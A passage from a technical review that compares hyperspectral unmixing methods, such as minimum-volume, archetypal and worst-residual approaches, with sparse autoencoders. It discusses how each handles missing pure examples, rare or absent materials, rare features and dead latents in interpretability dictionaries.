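| NMF-QMV | Factorization with a penalty on volume | 1.07° | 0.45° |
| MiSiCNet | Neural network with a penalty on simplex size | 2.98° | 0.87° |
| BayesianSMA | Statistical | 1.65° | 9.26° |
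| EDAA | Archetypal analysis | 0.65° | 4.82° |

An error of 4.7° can be enough to mistake one mineral for another, because some pairs of different materials in the library used for the pure-pixel image are only 4.44° apart.

On the image without pure pixels, the pure-pixel methods VCA and SiVM did about nine and sixteen times worse, respectively, while the three methods that penalize or minimize the size of the simplex all improved. The images also differ in their number of endmembers, and the spectra of the materials vary from pixel to pixel only in the first image, so the absence of pure pixels cannot account for all of these changes. The variation in spectra may be why SISAL did so badly on the first image.

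The statistical approach did not reliably solve the problem either. Bioucas-Dias and colleagues show a small example without pure pixels in which a Bayesian method from Dobigeon's group finds the endmembers but VCA and N-FINDR do not. But when Rasti and colleagues compared eleven methods on the image without pure pixels, a Bayesian method from Dobigeon's group ranked tenth.

### How much mixing is too much?

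For noise-free data, Lin, Ma and colleagues (2014) proved how much mixing Craig's approach can tolerate, in *Identifiability of the Simplex Volume Minimization Criterion for Blind Hyperspectral Unmixing*. They measure a pixel's purity by the length of its abundance vector a,

‖a‖ = √(a₁² + a₂² + … + a_N²)

which is 1 for a pure pixel and 1/√N for an equal mixture of all N materials. From this they define two measures for a whole image.

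- **Best purity, ρ,** is the largest ‖a‖ of any pixel. One very pure pixel is enough to make it high, even if every other material appears only in mixtures.
- **Uniform purity, γ,** describes how well the pixels cover the simplex in all directions. Take every possible mixture whose length is at most r. Then γ is the largest r for which the convex hull of the image's abundance vectors contains all those mixtures. It can never exceed ρ.

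For three or more endmembers, the smallest enclosing simplex can be unique and exactly right only if ρ > 1/√(N − 1), and it is guaranteed to be if γ > 1/√(N − 1). When only ρ exceeds this threshold, either outcome is possible.

| | N = 3 | N = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Length for an equal mixture, 1/√N | 0.577 | 0.316 |
| Threshold, 1/√(N − 1) | 0.707 | 0.333 |
| Largest abundance at the threshold, if the others are equal (2/N) | 67% | 20% |

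With three materials and a small r, the mixtures of length at most r fill a disc around the centre of the true triangle. The smallest triangle around a disc is equilateral, but it can turn to any angle without growing, so the data don't determine which one is correct. At the threshold, r = 0.707, the disc just touches the three sides of the true triangle. Above it, the sides cut off parts of the disc, and the resulting flat edges stop the smallest enclosing triangle from turning.

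Lin and colleagues point out that the threshold falls as N grows, but this is partly because the minimum length of a mixture falls too. In the table, a completely uniform mixture at N = 10 has a length of 0.316, close to the threshold of 0.333. This makes the falling threshold a less encouraging sign that the method tolerates heavier mixing when there are more materials. Despite its low threshold, the uniform condition also requires, for each material, some pixels that lack it completely. At the threshold, the ball of mixtures touches the centre of every face, where one material is absent, and a weighted average of pixels can contain none of a material only if every pixel in it contains none.

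With four or more endmembers, exact recovery is possible even if no pixel is purer than 51%. It is guaranteed if, for every pair of materials i and j, one pixel contains only those two and is more than half i, and another contains only those two and is more than half j. With three endmembers, the larger share must exceed two-thirds.

With two endmembers, exact recovery requires a pure pixel of each. All the data lie on a line between the endmembers, and the shortest segment that covers the data ends at the purest pixels. The same applies to the feature f that always appears with the same companion g. A simplex can extend outside the hull, but nothing in the data shows how far it should go, so the smallest simplex would stop at the same activation as an archetypal SAE.

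Lin and colleagues checked the theorems on simulated images of 1,000 pixels, discarding every pixel purer than a chosen limit. Over 50 random images per setting, the error was zero when the limit was above 1/√(N − 1) and positive otherwise. The simulated abundances came from a distribution that puts many pixels near the faces of the simplex, which is the favourable case. The theorems don't cover noise, and computing γ for a given image is NP-hard in general, so a researcher usually can't check whether the guarantee applies. The guarantee's condition is also stricter than practice requires. Two pixels on the faces are too few to meet it with six endmembers, yet NMF-QMV came within half a degree on that image.

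### Endmembers inside the hull

Everything above assumes that one simplex describes the whole image. Bioucas-Dias and colleagues give an example where this fails, which they call piecewise convex data. An aircraft records farmland, whose pixels mix two crops and soil, and a village, whose pixels mix pavement, roofs and trees. Except along the boundary, no pixel mixes materials from both places, so the data form two simplexes. A corner of one simplex can lie inside the convex hull of the whole image's data. An algorithm that looks for extreme points on or outside the hull will miss that corner, even if the image contains pure pixels of its material.

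With six materials and hundreds of bands, a spectrum is unlikely to lie inside the hull of the others, because it would have to be close to a blend of them, as a roof might happen to resemble a mixture of soil and crops. This should be more common among activations. When there are more features than dimensions, their directions cannot all be linearly independent, and a feature that is only ever weakly active can lie well inside the hull of strongly active ones.

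The remedy is to fit several simplexes at once. One method gives each pixel n a degree of membership uᵢₙ in each simplex i, with the memberships summing to one, and minimizes

J = Σᵢ [ Σₙ uᵢₙ² ‖yₙ − Mᵢaᵢₙ‖² + λ · (sum of squared distances between the corners of simplex i) ]

Farmland pixels get high membership in one simplex, village pixels in the other, and boundary pixels in both. The user must choose the number of simplexes, although a slower Bayesian version can estimate it.

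An SAE already does something similar, because it rebuilds each activation from a small set of atoms chosen for that activation. Even with the archetypal constraint, its atoms can lie anywhere inside the hull. Piecewise-convex data are therefore a problem mainly for methods that select extreme activations as candidate features, and less so for an SAE.

### Archetypal analysis as an unmixing method

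Zouaoui, Muhawenayo and colleagues (2022) applied archetypal analysis itself to unmixing in *Entropic Descent Archetypal Analysis for Blind Hyperspectral Unmixing*. With the pixels as the columns of X, they minimize

‖X − XBA‖²

where the columns of A and B are non-negative and sum to one. The endmembers are XB, weighted averages of pixels, and A holds the abundances. Their algorithm, EDAA, runs 50 times from different random starts and keeps the runs whose fit is within 5% of the best. From these it picks the run whose two most similar endmembers are least alike.

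They tested it on five real scenes, one of them with two different lists of materials. These are the average angles between the estimated endmembers and the reference spectra:

| Image (number of materials) | VCA | NMF-QMV | Plain archetypal analysis | EDAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samson (3) | 4.3° | 7.1° | 1.3° | 1.6° |
| Jasper Ridge (4) | 19.5° | 21.8° | 4.5° | 3.2° |
| Urban (4) | 26.7° | 22.4° | 6.2° | 5.4° |
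| Urban (6) | 30.2° | 29.9° | 15.1° | 8.6° |
| APEX (4) | 17.4° | 22.1° | 13.2° | 6.1° |
| Washington DC (6) | 20.5° | 23.9° | 18.7° | 12.4° |

Archetypal analysis looks much better on these figures than NMF-QMV, a minimum-volume method. Zouaoui and colleagues attribute NMF-QMV's poor results to spectra with negative values, which are physically impossible. One advantage of staying inside the hull is that an average of recorded spectra cannot have negative values.

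But the comparison favours the hull. Researchers had picked the reference spectra by hand from the images, so each one was a recorded pixel or close to one. If the images contained no pure pixels, a method that correctly estimated a spectrum purer than any pixel would have scored worse for it.

The simulated images avoid this problem. On them, EDAA's error was 0.65° with pure pixels and 4.82° without, almost the same as VCA's 0.53° and 4.70°. Zouaoui and colleagues write that archetypal analysis does not require pure pixels. It can run without them, and averaging several pixels makes it less sensitive to noise than choosing one. But in the linear mixing model no average of mixed pixels is pure, and averaging appears to have given EDAA no advantage over VCA on the image without pure pixels. EDAA's error on that image had a standard deviation of only 0.04° across the ten runs, so it was wrong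 by almost the same amount every time. This is a reason to doubt that the stability of an archetypal SAE is a sign of accuracy.

The real images contain another warning. On the six-material version of Urban, plain archetypal analysis missed the spectrum of metal by 41°, whereas EDAA came within 4.5°. Both methods obey the same constraint, so the hull did not exclude metal, and the difference must come from how they search. The archetypal SAE's poor reconstruction on Pythia-160m probably had a similar cause. (Zouaoui and colleagues say that the plain version missed dirt as well. Its map of where the dirt is was indeed much worse than EDAA's, but its dirt spectrum was slightly closer to the reference, at 11.1° against 13.3°.)

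### From pixels to activations

The most useful lesson for interpretability is that an algorithm can infer a pure direction from mixed data if each of the other components is sometimes absent, even if they are never all absent at once. This should also work well for activations, since most features are inactive on most tokens. An ordinary SAE can use these absences because its atoms can lie outside the data's convex hull.

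Features that are always active are the exception. Suppose one material makes up at least a fraction c of every pixel and the abundances are otherwise well spread. The smallest enclosing simplex then places that material's corner correctly but shifts every other corner toward it, so each of the other estimated endmembers contains a fraction c of that material. An offset shared by all activations could contaminate a dictionary in the same way, and so could the DINOv2 latents that encode a patch's position and are active across the whole dataset.

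The lack of pure examples is probably less harmful for activations than for pixels, provided that a feature's companions vary. In an image with six materials, each material has at most five companions to average over, and their spectra are too similar for their contributions to cancel. A feature may have hundreds of companions, and because they are nearly perpendicular, their contributions largely cancel. An error of 5° also matters less when unrelated features are nearly 90° apart than when two minerals differ by 4.44°.

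The theorems do not carry over, because they require the endmembers to be linearly independent. The archetypal dictionary for DINOv2 has 32,000 atoms, but a simplex in the model's 768-dimensional activation space has at most 769 corners. No enclosing simplex could have a corner for each atom, so putting N = 32,000 into the threshold formula would be meaningless.

The sum-to-one rule is another obstacle, which remote sensing can partly overcome. *Spectral Variability Aware Blind Hyperspectral Image Unmixing Based on Convex Geometry* (Drumetz, Chanussot and colleagues, 2019) describes a simple case in which uneven lighting multiplies a whole pixel by a factor ψ. Since the true abundances sum to one, the fitted weights sum to ψ, and dividing by that sum recovers the abundances. One can also remove the scaling before the endmembers are known, by choosing a vector u such that u·y is positive for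 every pixel y and replacing y with y/(u·y). This turns the cone of pixels back into a simplex. A suitable u is easy to find for spectra because they have no negative entries. No such u exists for centred activations, because u·x averages to zero over the data and so cannot be positive everywhere.

Finally, the theorems assume that every material appears somewhere in the image. If a material never appears, all the pixels lie on the face opposite its corner. The smallest simplex around them has one fewer corner and fits the data perfectly.

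## How did hyperspectral methods cope when a material was rare or missing?

Unmixing can go wrong even when an image contains pure pixels, because a material may cover only a few pixels or be missing from the image or from the list of spectra used to explain it. Pure-pixel algorithms such as VCA look for extreme pixels, so they should easily find a rare material, even one that covers a single pixel, unless an earlier processing step has removed what made that pixel distinctive.

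### How the first step can lose a rare material

The bands of a hyperspectral image are strongly correlated, so researchers usually begin by projecting the pixels onto a few directions that hold most of the signal. One standard tool is singular value decomposition (SVD), which finds the k directions that leave the smallest total squared residual. A pixel's residual is the part of it that the chosen directions cannot represent. Researchers then search for endmembers using only the projected pixels.

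The projection usually loses very little of the total signal power. In *Hyperspectral Image Denoising and Anomaly Detection Based on Low-rank and Sparse Representations* (2021), ten dimensions hold 99.99% of the power in an image of the Washington DC Mall. But a material can still be lost in the remaining 0.01%. In an image with 100,000 equally bright pixels, a projection could discard ten pixels entirely and still keep 99.99% of the power.

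Kuybeda, Malah and Barzohar (2007), in *Rank Estimation and Redundancy Reduction of High-Dimensional Noisy Signals*, simulated this problem with 100,000 pixels and 100 bands. Apart from noise, all pixels but one lay in the same five dimensions, and the remaining pixel added a sixth. They measured that pixel's strength as its squared length divided by the average squared length of the noise outside the five common dimensions. Even with the correct number of dimensions, SVD represented the rare pixel poorly until this ratio reached about 140. In the real images they examined, the ratio was at most 30.

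A rough calculation shows why SVD fails. If the noise has a variance of 1 in each band, the 100,000 pixels add about 100,000 to the total squared length along every direction. A rare pixel with a ratio of 30 adds only about 30 × 95 = 2,850 along its own direction, which is less than 3%. By chance alone, the strongest noise direction exceeds the average by about 6%, so SVD's sixth direction fits noise instead of the rare pixel.

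Yet the rare pixel stands out from other individual pixels. The squared length of a pixel's noise averages 95 and reaches only about 170 in the noisiest of the 100,000 pixels.

### Judging a fit by its worst pixel

Kuybeda and colleagues therefore replaced the total error with the worst one. If rᵢ is the residual of pixel i, the two criteria are:

SVD: minimize Σᵢ ‖rᵢ‖²

Worst case: minimize maxᵢ ‖rᵢ‖²

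The worst-case problem is hard to solve exactly, so they used an approximate algorithm, MX-SVD:

1. Find k directions with SVD, then find the pixel with the largest residual.
2. Add that pixel itself to the basis, remove its direction from the data, and use SVD to choose the other k − 1 directions.
3. Repeat, each time replacing one more SVD direction with the worst-represented pixel, until the basis consists of k pixels.
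4. Keep whichever of these bases has the smallest worst residual.

The method increases k until the largest residual is about what noise alone would produce. This test is usable because the maximum of many noise values varies little and extreme value theory predicts its distribution. In simulations with ten rare pixels, each in its own direction, the method became reliable at a ratio of about 2, which corresponds to a squared length of about 190, just above that of the noisiest ordinary pixel.

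Minimum description length (MDL), a standard way to choose the number of dimensions, missed all ten rare pixels when the ratio was low. Kuybeda and colleagues' formula puts MDL's turning point at a ratio of about 74 for 10,000 pixels and about 230 for 100,000, so adding ordinary pixels makes a fixed number of rare ones harder to find.

They also tried both methods on a real image of farmland with a few vehicles near the bottom edge. On the part without vehicles, both methods found seven dimensions. On the whole image, MDL still found seven, while the worst-case method found ten and included four individual pixels in its basis.

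In a follow-up, Kuybeda, Malah and Barzohar (2009), in *Anomaly Preserving ℓ2,∞-Optimal Dimensionality Reduction over a Grassmann Manifold*, introduced MOOSE, which starts from MX-SVD's answer and gradually rotates the subspace to lower the worst residual. They tested it on four real images with 65 bands. They allowed only ten dimensions, although they estimated that the images needed 15 to 20, so rare and common materials had to compete for space. These are the largest residuals on vehicles and small farm structures, rounded to whole numbers:

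| Image | SVD | HySime | MX-SVD | MOOSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 201 | 181 | 83 | 82 |
| 2 | 1,881 | 1,855 | 313 | 208 |
| 3 | 453 | 403 | 84 | 71 |
| 4 | 750 | 755 | 446 | 384 |

With SVD and HySime, the worst-represented pixel in every image was on one of these objects. Both methods are based on squared error. Bioucas-Dias and colleagues used HySime to estimate that the Cuprite scene has 18 dimensions, so their estimate may leave out minerals that occur in only a few pixels.

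The table favours MX-SVD and MOOSE because it scores the methods on the kind of error they try to minimize. SVD has the smallest total squared error by definition, so the other methods must represent the rest of the image slightly worse on average, and the table doesn't show by how much. For someone looking for vehicles, though, a ninefold reduction in the second image is probably worth that loss of accuracy.

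### Why rare materials look like errors

N-FINDR and VCA can find a material from one pixel, but they are also likely to select a faulty pixel as an endmember if its reading lies far from the rest of the data. They look for a fixed number of endmembers, so the false one takes the place of a real one.

Minimum-volume methods have a similar problem. Noise pushes some pixels outside the true simplex, and a simplex that encloses them all can be much too large. Bioucas-Dias and colleagues explain that SISAL avoids this by penalizing negative abundances instead of forbidding them. An abundance of −0.1 adds 0.1 to the penalty, which the algorithm balances against the volume of the simplex. But this tolerance for outliers can also exclude a rare material. If the material appears in only three pixels, the penalty for leaving them outside may be too small to justify enlarging the simplex to include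 them.

The extreme-value test helps, but it can only show that a residual is too large to be noise, so a residual caused by a broken detector could pass as easily as one caused by a vehicle. The test also needs an accurate model of the noise. Kuybeda and colleagues assumed Gaussian noise independent between bands, and had to estimate and rescale the noise in each band before using the method on real images.

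MX-SVD also copies noisy pixels into its basis, which tilts the subspace. In a simulation with ten rare pixels spread over five dimensions, its worst residual was larger than noise alone would explain. MOOSE corrected this but took about twice as much computing time.

Activations contain no sensor noise, so an extreme activation reflects something the model computed. This makes it less risky to take outliers seriously. But unlike sensor noise, an SAE's reconstruction error has no known distribution, so the extreme-value test doesn't provide a threshold above which an error must come from a missing feature.

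### When the library lacks a material

Analysts can take endmembers from a library of laboratory spectra instead of estimating them from an image, and then estimate only the abundances. If a material in the pixel is missing from the library, the fit can assign its signal to other materials.

Suppose the library contains only grass and soil, with made-up spectra of (0.2, 0.8, 0.4) and (0.6, 0.4, 0.4) in three bands. A pixel is 50% grass, 30% soil and 20% a third material. The table shows the best fit for three different versions of that material, with abundances that must be non-negative and sum to one:

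| Missing spectrum | Pixel | Fitted grass | Fitted soil | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X: (0.4, 0.6, 0.4) | (0.36, 0.64, 0.40) | 60% | 40% | None |
| Y: (0.4, 0.6, 0.9) | (0.36, 0.64, 0.50) | 60% | 40% | 0.1 in the third band |
| Z: (0.0, 1.0, 0.4) | (0.28, 0.72, 0.40) | 80% | 20% | None |

The abundances are wrong in all three cases, but only Y leaves a residual. X is an equal blend of grass and soil, so the fit splits X's share between them. Y has the same effect on the abundances, but it leaves a residual in the third band because neither grass nor soil can reproduce its brightness there. The residual is proportional to Y's share of the pixel, so at 2% instead of 20% it would be 0.01, which noise could easily hide.

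Z is a more extreme version of grass. It leaves no residual in this pixel because the soil share can shrink to compensate. In a pixel of pure Z, an exact fit would need 150% grass and −50% soil. According to the manual for NV5 Geospatial's unmixing software, having many fractions above one or below zero is a sign that an endmember is missing or inaccurate. The manual also recommends checking a map of the errors. Forbidding negative fractions removes this warning, but the pure pixel then has a residual of (−0.2, 0.2, 0).

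An SAE's codes cannot be negative and have no upper limit, so impossible fractions cannot warn of a missing feature. The codes also don't have to sum to one, which gives the fit more room to imitate the missing feature. For the pixel with Y, dropping the sum-to-one rule changes the abundances to 62% grass and 45% soil and reduces the length of the residual from 0.100 to 0.087.

*Space object identification and classification from hyperspectral material analysis* describes a deliberate version of this test that removes spectra from a library of spacecraft materials and repeats the unmixing. It predicts that the algorithm will probably adjust the shares of the other materials to imitate the missing ones, and proposes examining the residual for signs of the missing materials.

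A small residual is weak evidence that a fit uses the right materials, because a more flexible fit can lower the residual without improving the abundances. *Comparison of Imaging Models for Spectral Unmixing in Oil Painting* first fitted paint mixtures using only the pigments they contained, then let the fit choose from a larger library. The squared error of the spectra fell by a factor of about ten, but the estimated concentrations became slightly less accurate. In *Fast Unmixing and Change Detection in Multitemporal Hyperspectral Data* (2021), a method that estimates its endmembers from the image reconstructed the pixels more closely than library methods did, but its abundances were less accurate.

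The opposite inference is safer, because a residual that is clearly larger than noise and forms a pattern means something is wrong with the list of endmembers or with the mixing model. Iterative error analysis, an older pure-pixel algorithm, applies this idea by unmixing the image repeatedly and choosing each new endmember to reduce the remaining error.

### Blending an imperfect library

Even a library that lists every material may have slightly wrong spectra, since lighting, the atmosphere and variation within a material all change what the camera records. Rasti, Zouaoui and colleagues (2023), in *SUnAA*, address this by letting endmembers be blends of library spectra. With the pixels as the columns of Y and the library spectra as the columns of D, they minimize

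‖Y − DBA‖²

This is the same archetypal analysis that EDAA uses, with the same constraints on A and B, but the library replaces the image's pixels. The endmembers, DB, can therefore be purer than any pixel in the image.

On the first of two simulated images, whose five endmembers came from a library of 240 spectra, SUnAA's overall error in the abundances was 9% (converted from decibels) at a signal-to-noise ratio of 30 decibels. Fitting the whole library directly, with abundances that sum to one, gave an error of 38%. On the second, harder image, which had six endmembers and no pure pixels, SUnAA's error was 29% and the next best method's was 43%. On the real Cuprite scene, SUnAA's maps of chalcedony and alunite looked closer to the geological map than those of the other methods.

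These results are good evidence that SUnAA can choose and adjust spectra, but not that it can cope with a missing material. The endmembers in the first image came straight from the library. In the example with grass and soil, SUnAA could not construct Y, because any blend of the two has a brightness of 0.4 in the third band and Y has 0.9. SUnAA's endmembers must lie in the convex hull of the library, just as the atoms of an archetypal SAE must lie in the convex hull of recorded activations.

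A blend inside the hull may also be wrong. Rasti, Koirala and Scheunders (2026) warn in *MiSiSUn* that when an image has no pure pixels, the blended endmembers may not match the real ones. They add a penalty that pulls the endmembers toward the image's average spectrum, which keeps the simplex small. On simulated images, this improved on earlier library methods by one to just over three decibels. An improvement of three decibels reduces the abundance error by about 30%. The penalty only helps to choose among blends that are already available.

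Both methods also minimize total squared error and require the number of endmembers in advance. A rare material may therefore not get an endmember even if its exact spectrum is in the library.

### A material in no pixel

A spectral library can include a material that the image lacks, because someone measured that material elsewhere. A correct fit gives it an abundance of zero in every pixel, and its spectrum stays in the library for the next image. A dictionary learned only from the image has no entry for the material, and the residual doesn't show that the entry is missing.

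The same distinction applies to an SAE. If a feature is active on some recorded activations but has no atom, it can show up in the reconstruction error on those activations, unless other atoms approximate it as grass and soil approximated X. A dormant feature doesn't affect the error on any recorded activation, so looking at the worst error instead of the average doesn't help. Reconstruction error can reveal such a feature only on a new input that activates it.

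## How rare can a feature be before an ordinary sparse autoencoder misses it?

An ordinary SAE can place its atoms anywhere, since they aren't confined to a convex hull, but it can still miss a rare feature. The training data may not contain the feature, or training may lower the loss more by using the available latents for something else. As features get rarer, the second problem usually arises well before the first.

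### The arithmetic of rarity

If a feature is active on a fraction p of tokens, and tokens are independent, the probability that it is active on none of N tokens is

(1 − p)^N ≈ e^(−pN)

A feature that is active on one token in a billion has a 37% chance of never activating in a dataset of a billion tokens, and a 5% chance in a dataset of three billion. These figures assume that tokens are independent. In real text, features like the one for Base64 occur in bursts, so they are more likely to be absent than these figures suggest.

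Suppose the feature does occur, with strength s, and its direction is perpendicular to everything else. Without an atom for it, it adds ps² to the average squared error. An atom removes most of that but incurs the sparsity penalty λ. The best code is s − λ/2, and the loss falls by

p(s − λ/2)²

as long as s is greater than λ/2. If s is smaller, the loss is lowest with the latent off, however common the feature is.

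The same latent could instead split a common feature. Suppose a feature active on one token in 1,000 has two equally common variants whose directions have a cosine similarity of 0.9. One atom halfway between them misses 5% of each variant's squared length. If we ignore the penalty, adding a second atom lowers the loss as much as adding an atom for a new feature of the same strength that is active on one token in 20,000. This reduction is 50 times what an atom for an equally strong one-in-a-million feature would give, so the rare feature would have to be about seven times stronger to lower the loss as much.

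Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, turn this trade-off into a general model. If nᵢ latents represent feature i, and Lᵢ(nᵢ) is the loss that remains when it is active, training minimizes

Σᵢ pᵢ Lᵢ(nᵢ)

where the nᵢ add up to the size of the dictionary. If each feature needs just one latent, the best dictionary of a million latents contains the million most common features. But some features vary within a space of several dimensions, for example around a circle. When Michaud and colleagues trained small SAEs on points from a circle, the loss kept falling as more latents divided it into shorter arcs, and it levelled off only after dozens of latents. They also simulated a case where the most common feature could absorb latents without limit and every other feature needed one. In the worst setting, a dictionary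 of 100 million latents contained only 3 million features.

In the model, the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to i^−(1+α), and the loss on a feature with n latents is proportional to n^−β. Common features crowd out rare ones if β is smaller than α, but Michaud and colleagues do not settle whether it is in real SAEs. They measured how latents' frequencies fall with rank in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, and got exponents between −0.57 and −0.74. They say this suggests an α of about 0.5 to 0.7. But their formula makes the exponent −(1+α), so α would be negative and there would be no crowding out. Latents' frequencies may also differ from those of the features.

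Their toy experiments also give some reason for optimism. When the strength of a circular or spherical feature varied, as it probably does in real models, the loss stopped improving after about two latents per dimension. But *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) finds that SAEs often do represent a curved feature with scattered latents that each respond to a small part of it. We do not yet know how many rare features this displaces.

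### Which concepts had a latent in Claude 3 Sonnet?

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) measured how a concept's frequency affects whether an SAE finds it. They trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. To test a concept, they gave the model a short prompt about it, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five latents most active on the last token. Claude described what each latent responded to, and a person judged whether any description was specifically about the concept.

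They did this for 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods) and counted how often each name occurred in text similar to the SAEs' training data. In all three SAEs, the frequency at which a concept had an even chance of having a latent was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents:

| Latents in the SAE | Dead latents | Live latents | Frequency for an even chance |
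|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million | Just under 1 in 1.0 million |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million | Just under 1 in 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 12 million | Just under 1 in 12 million |

By this rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion live latents, over 80 times as many as the largest SAE had. If each feature has to appear a fixed number of times during training, the number of training tokens must grow by the same factor. Templeton and colleagues note that training compute scales with the number of latents times the number of tokens, so training would take about 7,000 times as much compute.

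These SAEs probably missed rare concepts because their dictionaries had far too few latents to cover the concepts in the data, not because the rare ones were absent. A concept with a frequency of one in 12 million occurs about 80 times in a billion tokens.

The link with frequency is strong but has more than one possible cause. The SAEs' training data resembled Claude's own, so concepts that were rare in one were also rare in the other, and Claude may have represented them only weakly. But Claude had certainly learned some of the concepts that lacked a latent. It could list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many of them, yet only about 60% of the boroughs had a latent in the largest SAE. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah makes a similar argument about San Francisco. The SAE had latents for some neighbourhoods, but Claude had also learned about small coffee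 shops and street intersections, and there must be at least a hundred such places per neighbourhood. Olah concludes that Claude probably has at least 100 times as many features as the SAE found, and that the rarest may be impossible to resolve in practice.

That estimate assumes that each coffee shop has its own feature, which may not be true. Templeton and colleagues point out that a latent for large non-capital cities and another for places in New York state would together identify New York City. A concept without its own latent can therefore still be present in the reconstruction, but an auditor reading through the list of latents would not find it.

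### Rare features in tests with known answers

Nobody has a complete list of a real model's features to compare a dictionary with. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore made artificial activations from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave each SAE 3,200 latents and the correct sparsity, and counted a feature as recovered if some dictionary atom had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

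| Type of SAE | Recovered when all features are equally common | Recovered when frequencies vary widely |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka | Almost none | 7–9% |

In the second test, feature frequencies ranged from about one in 16 to one in 300,000. All four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance, but almost all the features they recovered were among the most common. If recovery had followed frequency exactly, the cutoff would have been about one in 1,100 for TopK and one in 35 for the other three. Both cutoffs are much worse than the one in 3,200 that the rule from Claude 3 Sonnet would predict, though that rule was based on a looser test of whether a concept had a latent.

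The drop from 99.9% to 43% for TopK is good evidence that rarity matters even when there are enough latents for every feature. The other three types failed even when no features were rare, so rarity was not their main problem. The test was also unusually hard because 20 random directions were active in only 100 dimensions. Interference from the other features typically shifts a reading along one feature's direction by about 45% of that feature's strength. This interference should be considerably smaller in a model with thousands of dimensions.

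The number of active latents also matters. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, reports an experiment with 128 artificial features in which a TopK SAE recovered 98.4% with 20 active latents per input but only 23.4% with 50. A search could therefore miss a feature because of the SAE's settings. It could also miss one because of the feature's shape, since Hindupur and colleagues found that TopK SAEs reconstruct a concept badly if it occupies more dimensions than the number of latents allowed to be active.

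Rare concepts are also harder to test. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) matched latents to labelled attributes in bird photographs. Purple underparts were a rare attribute, and none of the four images retrieved through the match for it showed a bird with them. According to the study, larger dictionaries also produce more accidental matches between latents and labels. This problem is likely to be worst for rare attributes, because a latent needs to coincide with only a few positive examples.

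### A rarely active latent may not be a rare feature

*Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* (Nanda, 2023) shows why looking for rarely active latents can fail to find a model's rare features. Nanda trained an SAE with 16,384 latents on a one-layer language model, using two billion tokens. About 60% of the latents were active on fewer than one token in 10,000, and these formed a separate cluster from the rest.

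Almost all of these latents had nearly the same encoder direction, which is compared with the activation to determine whether a latent is active, so they were not thousands of different rare features. The encoder directions of 97.5% of the latents in the cluster had a cosine similarity above 0.95 to the cluster's average, and on one input 95% of the latents were active at once. Their atoms, however, pointed in many different directions. Nanda could not interpret the latents, and they barely affected how well the reconstructed activations worked in the model.

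A commenter suggested that these latents were dying. The sparsity penalty pushes a useless latent's encoder toward a direction in which almost all activations fall on the inactive side. Many useless latents could converge on the same direction, which would explain why a second SAE with a different random seed found it too. As they become less active, they receive fewer updates, so they could stay almost dead for a long time. Nanda found this persuasive, but it doesn't explain why the latents' frequencies rose late in training, when they should have kept falling.

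Some rarely active latents respond to something specific. *SharedSAE* (2026) trained one dictionary for four language models and looked at latents active on 20 to 99 of 100,000 tokens. For each of its selected examples, including a latent that responds to the word "free", the 15 positions with the strongest activation were the same in all four models. This agreement is much better evidence of a specific response than low frequency alone, but these latents are active on at least one token in 5,000, far more often than the rarest concepts in the Claude test.

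### Dead latents and attempts to revive them

A latent that never activates receives no gradient from the reconstruction, so ordinary training cannot turn it back on. Templeton and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it never activated in a sample of ten million tokens. This test can mistake a rare latent for a dead one. A latent that activates on one token in 12 million, which is about as rare as the largest SAE could be expected to cover, has a 43% chance of never activating in the sample. For a latent that activates on one token in a billion, the chance is 99%. Rare features probably don't explain why 65% of the latents were dead, but deleting every latent counted as dead could remove some useful ones.

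Reviving dead latents makes more latents available for rare features, but the possible gain is modest. If all 33.6 million latents in the largest SAE had been live, the threshold given by the rule from the Claude test would have fallen from about one in 12 million to one in 34 million. Some of the revived latents might just split common features further.

Reviving dead latents can also work against rare features. Nanda reset the weights of any latent active on fewer than one token in 100,000, and acknowledged that this would prevent the SAE from learning features rarer than that. *LANGSAE EDITING* (2026) takes a gentler approach, adding a penalty to the loss for each latent whose frequency is below a target, equal to the square of the shortfall. With a target of one in 1,000, for example, a latent that correctly detects a one-in-a-million feature would incur 99.8% of the penalty for a dead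 latent.

A frequency target can help if it is right. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe Group Bias Adaptation, a method that gives groups of latents different target frequencies. On the artificial data with 128 features, it recovered all of them when the targets covered the features' true frequencies, but only 3.9% when the targets did not. Someone looking for an unknown feature would not know which target to set.

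### What is in the reconstruction error?

Olah called features too rare for an SAE to find the "dark matter" of neural networks, and researchers have since applied the term to the reconstruction error as a whole. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, proposed that the error has three parts:

error = features without an atom + dense part + mistakes made by the SAE

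The dense part is anything in the activation that is not a sum of a few features. The SAE's mistakes include slightly wrong atoms and codes.

To separate these parts, Engels and colleagues fitted a linear map that predicts the error from the original activation. A missing feature is part of the activation, so the map can predict the feature's contribution if its direction is sufficiently separate from those of the learned features. The SAE's own mistakes should be harder to predict this way because they depend on its nonlinear encoder. Across SAEs of different sizes and sparsities for two Gemma 2 models, the map explained 15% to 72% of the variance in the error, which Engels and colleagues summarize as about half.

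In the middle layers, larger SAEs had a smaller predictable error, while the unpredictable error stayed about the same at a given sparsity. This would happen if the extra latents were learning missing features that had been in the predictable part. Their fitted curve suggests that even a very large SAE would have some predictable error, which they attribute to the dense part. Missing features would then make up less than half of a typical SAE's error. But this estimate depends on the method's assumptions. The method worked when they removed atoms from a real SAE and added known amounts of noise, but not on sums of random vectors.

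This experiment also provides little evidence about very rare features, because it used only about 247,000 activations. A one-in-a-million feature has a 78% chance of not appearing in any of them. The missing features it detected must mostly have been more common than that.

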